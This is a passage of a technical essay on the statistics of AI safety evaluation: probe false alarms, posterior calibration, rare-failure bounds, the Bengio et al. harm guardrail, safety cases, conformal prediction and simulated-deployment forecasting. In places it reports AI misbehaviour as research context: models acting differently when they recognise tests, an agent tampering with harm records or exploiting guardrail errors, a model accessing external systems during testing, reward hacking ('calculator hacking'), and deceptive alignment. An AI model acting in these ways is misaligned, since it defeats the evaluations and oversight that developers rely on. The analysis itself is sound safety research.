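Even when a detector's error rates are well measured, nearly all of its alarms can be false. Suppose a probe flags 90% of cases where a dangerous condition is present and 1% of cases where it is absent. If the condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, a million cases include 100 with the condition and 999,900 without it. The probe flags 90 of the first group and 9,999 of the second. The probability that a flagged case has the condition is therefore 90/10,089, or about 0.9%.

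The alarm is still informative, because it multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.01 = 90. Reviewing the flagged 1% of cases would find 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. A second alarm from an independent detector with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 90 again and raise the probability to 45%. But two probes on the same activations are unlikely to be independent, and if the second repeats the first one's mistakes, its alarm adds no information. A different kind of check, such as the language model that Google DeepMind paired with its Gemini probes, is more likely to make different mistakes.

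The same arithmetic applies to a calibrated probability. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If a probe calibrated on such data outputs 99%, the odds of a positive case are 99 to 1. In use, where the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, the same output implies odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. This correction works only if activations within each class have the same distribution in use as in the calibration data.

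An analyst also needs a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 100 harmless test cases gives an estimate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. As the rate rises across that interval, the probability that a flagged case is dangerous falls from 26% to 0.2%.

### Stop, defer or proceed

A posterior that is too narrow mainly removes reasons to investigate further. To see this, take the posterior from the one-variable example, with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.45, and suppose the system causes harm if z exceeds 2. The developer has three options:

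- Proceeding costs 1,000 if z exceeds 2 and nothing otherwise.
- Stopping costs 100 in lost benefits.
- Deferring costs 10 for an investigation that reveals z, after which the developer stops or proceeds accordingly.

If p is the probability that z exceeds 2, the expected costs are 1,000p for proceeding, 100 for stopping and 10 + 100p for deferring. Proceeding is best when p is below 1.1%, stopping is best when it is above 90%, and deferring is best in between. The table shows what happens if an approximation halves the standard deviation.

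| Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Probability that z exceeds 2 | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.45 (correct) | 3.7% | Defer |
| 1.2 | 0.22 (too narrow) | 0.02% | Proceed |
| 2.4 | 0.45 (correct) | 81% | Defer |
| 2.4 | 0.22 (too narrow) | 96% | Stop |

In the first pair, the narrow posterior leads the developer to proceed, with an expected loss of 37, compared with 14 for deferring. In the second pair, the developer stops, with a loss of 100, compared with 91 for deferring. A posterior that is too wide also leads to mistakes, but here they cause smaller losses. With a mean of 0.5, the correct probability of harm is 0.04% and the developer should proceed. Doubling the standard deviation raises the probability to 4.7% and leads to an unnecessary investigation, with a loss of about 10.

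These decisions depend on the assumed losses. If the loss from harm is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the developer should proceed only when the probability of harm is below 0.01%. As the harm becomes more serious, the decision depends on probabilities further into the tail of the posterior, where accuracy is harder to check.

### Rare failures and small tests

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so an evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the bound is about 3/n. A rate below 0.1% could still mean up to 1,000 failures in a million uses, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

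Checking whether very small probabilities are calibrated takes a large number of test cases. If a system assigns a 0.01% probability of harm to each of many cases, it would take about 30,000 harm-free cases to confirm with 95% confidence that harm occurs no more often than that. A test of 1,000 cases would have a 37% chance of finding no harm even if the true rate were ten times higher than the system predicted.

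Good coverage at the 90% level is only weak evidence that a posterior's tail is accurate. For example, a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom can be scaled to have the same centre and 90% interval as a Gaussian, but its tails are heavier. The probability of a value more than four Gaussian standard deviations above the centre is 0.003% for the Gaussian and 0.5% for the t distribution. A test of 90% intervals can't distinguish these posteriors, yet they imply different decisions in the previous example, even if harm costs only 1,000, provided the danger level lies that far out and investigation costs less than about 5.

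The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are ten rewordings each of 300 scenarios, and rewordings of a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only 300 independent trials and the bound rises to 1%. If the method that labels the outcomes detects only half of the failures, a bound of 0.1% on detected failures means a bound of 0.2% on all failures.

### When inputs in use differ from the test

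Posterior averaging should help with unfamiliar inputs, because networks that make the same predictions on the training data can make different ones elsewhere. But it sometimes makes predictions worse, because the data leave some weights undetermined and the posterior for those weights is just the prior.

Suppose a classifier's score is 1 − max(wx₂, 0), where w is an unknown weight with a standard Gaussian prior. The correct label is positive whatever the value of x₂. The input x₂ was 0 throughout training, so the training data contain no information about w, and ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights sets w to 0. If x₂ rises to 5 in use, the ordinary network's score is still 1, which gives a 73% probability of a positive label. In the posterior, w is negative in half of the draws, which also leaves the score at 1. In the other half, max(wx₂, 0) is positive and lowers the score,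 often by a lot. The average probability over all draws is about 46%, so averaging changes the prediction from correct to wrong.

If x₂ had mattered, the extra uncertainty would have been appropriate. The posterior can't distinguish whether x₂ matters because the training data contained no evidence either way. Corrupted images also activate input directions that hardly varied in training, so this effect may be one reason Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was inaccurate on them.

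A model that recognises tests creates a different kind of shift, because it may behave differently in use even if the test tasks are realistic. Monitoring the model in use might catch the change, but several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

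Suppose a model considers that it might be in a test in 90% of test cases. It may not behave differently as a result, but if an evaluator can't rule that out, only the other 10% of cases are clear evidence about behaviour in use. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, that leaves 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even this bound assumes that the 300 cases are otherwise typical. Neither more tests of the same kind nor a more accurate posterior computed from them would remove the problem. A probe trained on test transcripts may also learn features of the test situation, and its calibration on further tests would not reveal this.

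### Bounding harm with a cautious theory

Most of the calculations so far average over the posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes acting on a single theory that is pessimistic but plausible under the posterior. A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, together with a probability of harm for each possible action. Before each action, a guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

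They derive two kinds of bound, both for a countable set of theories that includes the true one, τ*, with a prior probability above zero. The simpler kind also requires the theories to be distinct and the observations to be independent draws from one distribution. For each action, the guardrail finds the theory τ̃ with the largest value of

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ, data)

After enough observations, the probability of harm under τ̃ is at least as high as under the true theory, τ*. By then, τ* has the highest posterior probability. Since τ̃ has the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, and its posterior probability is no higher than that of τ*, its probability of harm can't be lower. However, the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, so a user can't tell when the bound begins to hold.

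An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are rarely independent draws. For this case, the guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound on the probability of harm is the highest value given by any of the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every time step with probability at least 1 − δ.

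For example, suppose three theories started with equal prior probabilities and now stand as follows.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The posterior average is about 1.1%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and drops C, because 0.01/1 is less than 0.05, and the bound is 5%. But the true theory's prior probability is one third, so δ must exceed 0.15, and the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 85%. With α = 0.005, that probability rises to about 98.5%, but the guardrail also keeps C, which raises the bound to 60%.

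Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action's average reward depended on a hidden vector of ten binary values, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward exceeded a limit. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had 1,024 equally likely vectors, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005.

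Realistic problems would have far more theories. If the true one has a prior probability of one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below one in 20 million. A theory with a posterior probability of one in 10 million that predicted harm would still pass this cut-off and could block the action. A sample of 1,000 posterior draws would almost certainly not include such a theory, and a variational approximation could easily miss it. The guarantee therefore depends on the part of the posterior that sampling and variational methods represent worst. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities are hard to compute and ask how to correct for errors in the learned estimates, including errors that an agent could learn to exploit.

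The assumption that the set includes the true theory is also hard to satisfy. If the set leaves it out, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, but the harm they predict needn't bound the true harm.

Identifiability causes a further problem. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so more data does not change their relative odds. If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until the first failure. If the correct theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt to tamper.

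This cautious rule could also help with features whose meaning is still ambiguous. In the unknown-sign model with x = 3, the probability that z exceeds 2 is 3.7% under one sign and practically zero under the other. The posterior average is 1.8%, but a guardrail that keeps both signs would use the higher value, 3.7%.

### Safety cases and technical standards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable in a given use. It could state the probability that each claim in the argument is false. Safety cases for AI are at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes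 the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out in November 2026. Developers contain models in isolated environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely during internal use, and add protections against misuse and misalignment at release. Using several layers reduces dependence on any single measurement, which is useful when feature readings have errors that are hard to quantify. But multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the overall risk only if the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same actions.

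The criterion for release has been a matter of judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership approves or rejects. This wording sets no probability of harm or level of confidence, so a posterior interval could inform the decision but not settle it. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test.

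Formal standards have so far concentrated on how organisations manage risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, among its influences. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework in May as an explanation of how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A management standard can require a developer to assess risks and document the results, but that requirement doesn't specify how often a 90% interval for an internal feature must contain the true value.

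AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop practices with industry that could later inform more specific technical standards, though AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements. A useful standard for feature readings would call for separate evidence on each claim in the chain, because a single confidence figure can hide an untested claim.

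### Conformal prediction

Some methods give error rates without a posterior. Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor into intervals with a guaranteed coverage rate, even if the predictor's model is wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg treat it as a complement to Bayesian methods and ensembles. A simple version for 90% intervals works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training the predictor.
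2. Compute the size of the prediction error on each.
3. Find the k-th smallest error, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add and subtract this error from every new prediction to form an interval.

With 99 labelled cases, the method uses the 90th smallest error. The guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. Simulation-based calibration uses a similar argument about ranks, but here the cases are real and the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong.

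In the earlier example with the wrong noise variance, the analyst's nominal 90% intervals extended 0.58 on either side of the estimate and contained the latent value only 57% of the time. With many labelled cases, conformal prediction would widen them to about 1.22 on either side and restore 90% coverage. But the method needs known values of z, which rarely exist for learned features. It is more practical for probes, because people can supply the labels.

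Conformal prediction also doesn't solve the problem of rare events. Finite intervals with 99.99% coverage require at least 9,999 labelled cases. Because the guarantee is an average over all cases, a method could fail on every dangerous case and still reach 99.99% coverage if danger occurs once in 10,000 cases. An analyst can calibrate separately on dangerous cases, but then needs enough examples of them. The guarantee may also fail under distribution shift, because cases from a test and from real use may not be exchangeable.

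### Measuring failure rates directly

A developer who mainly wants to know how often a model misbehaves can skip internal features and count failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this by simulating use of an OpenAI model before its release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then labels misbehaviour in the replies. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. The researchers later compare this forecast with the rate in actual use.

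Because the conversations are real, the new model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Its replies indicated awareness of an evaluation about as often as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional tests. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Detecting rare behaviour requires a large sample. The lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, and by the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 conversations without a case.

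The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a behaviour's rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. An existing test, made up of prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past, covered some of the same types of prohibited content. For those types, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test. But a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and had no advantage in the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance.

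The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since two cases in 100,000 independent replies, for example, would give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behave differently. To separate this effect from changes in the conversations, they had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own release as well as to older ones. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

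Direct testing doesn't rely on the first and last claims in the chain, that the feature is identifiable and that it is linked to the harm. It still requires accurate labels and realistic conditions. The study excluded conversations with file attachments, as well as business and programming products, so its rates don't necessarily apply there. It counts only misbehaviour that occurs in the sampled conversations and that the labelling model can detect from a single reply, so a model that misbehaves only in response to a very rare trigger could pass. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Evidence from internal features could be valuable here, but this is also where calibration is hardest to establish, because there are few known examples to test against.
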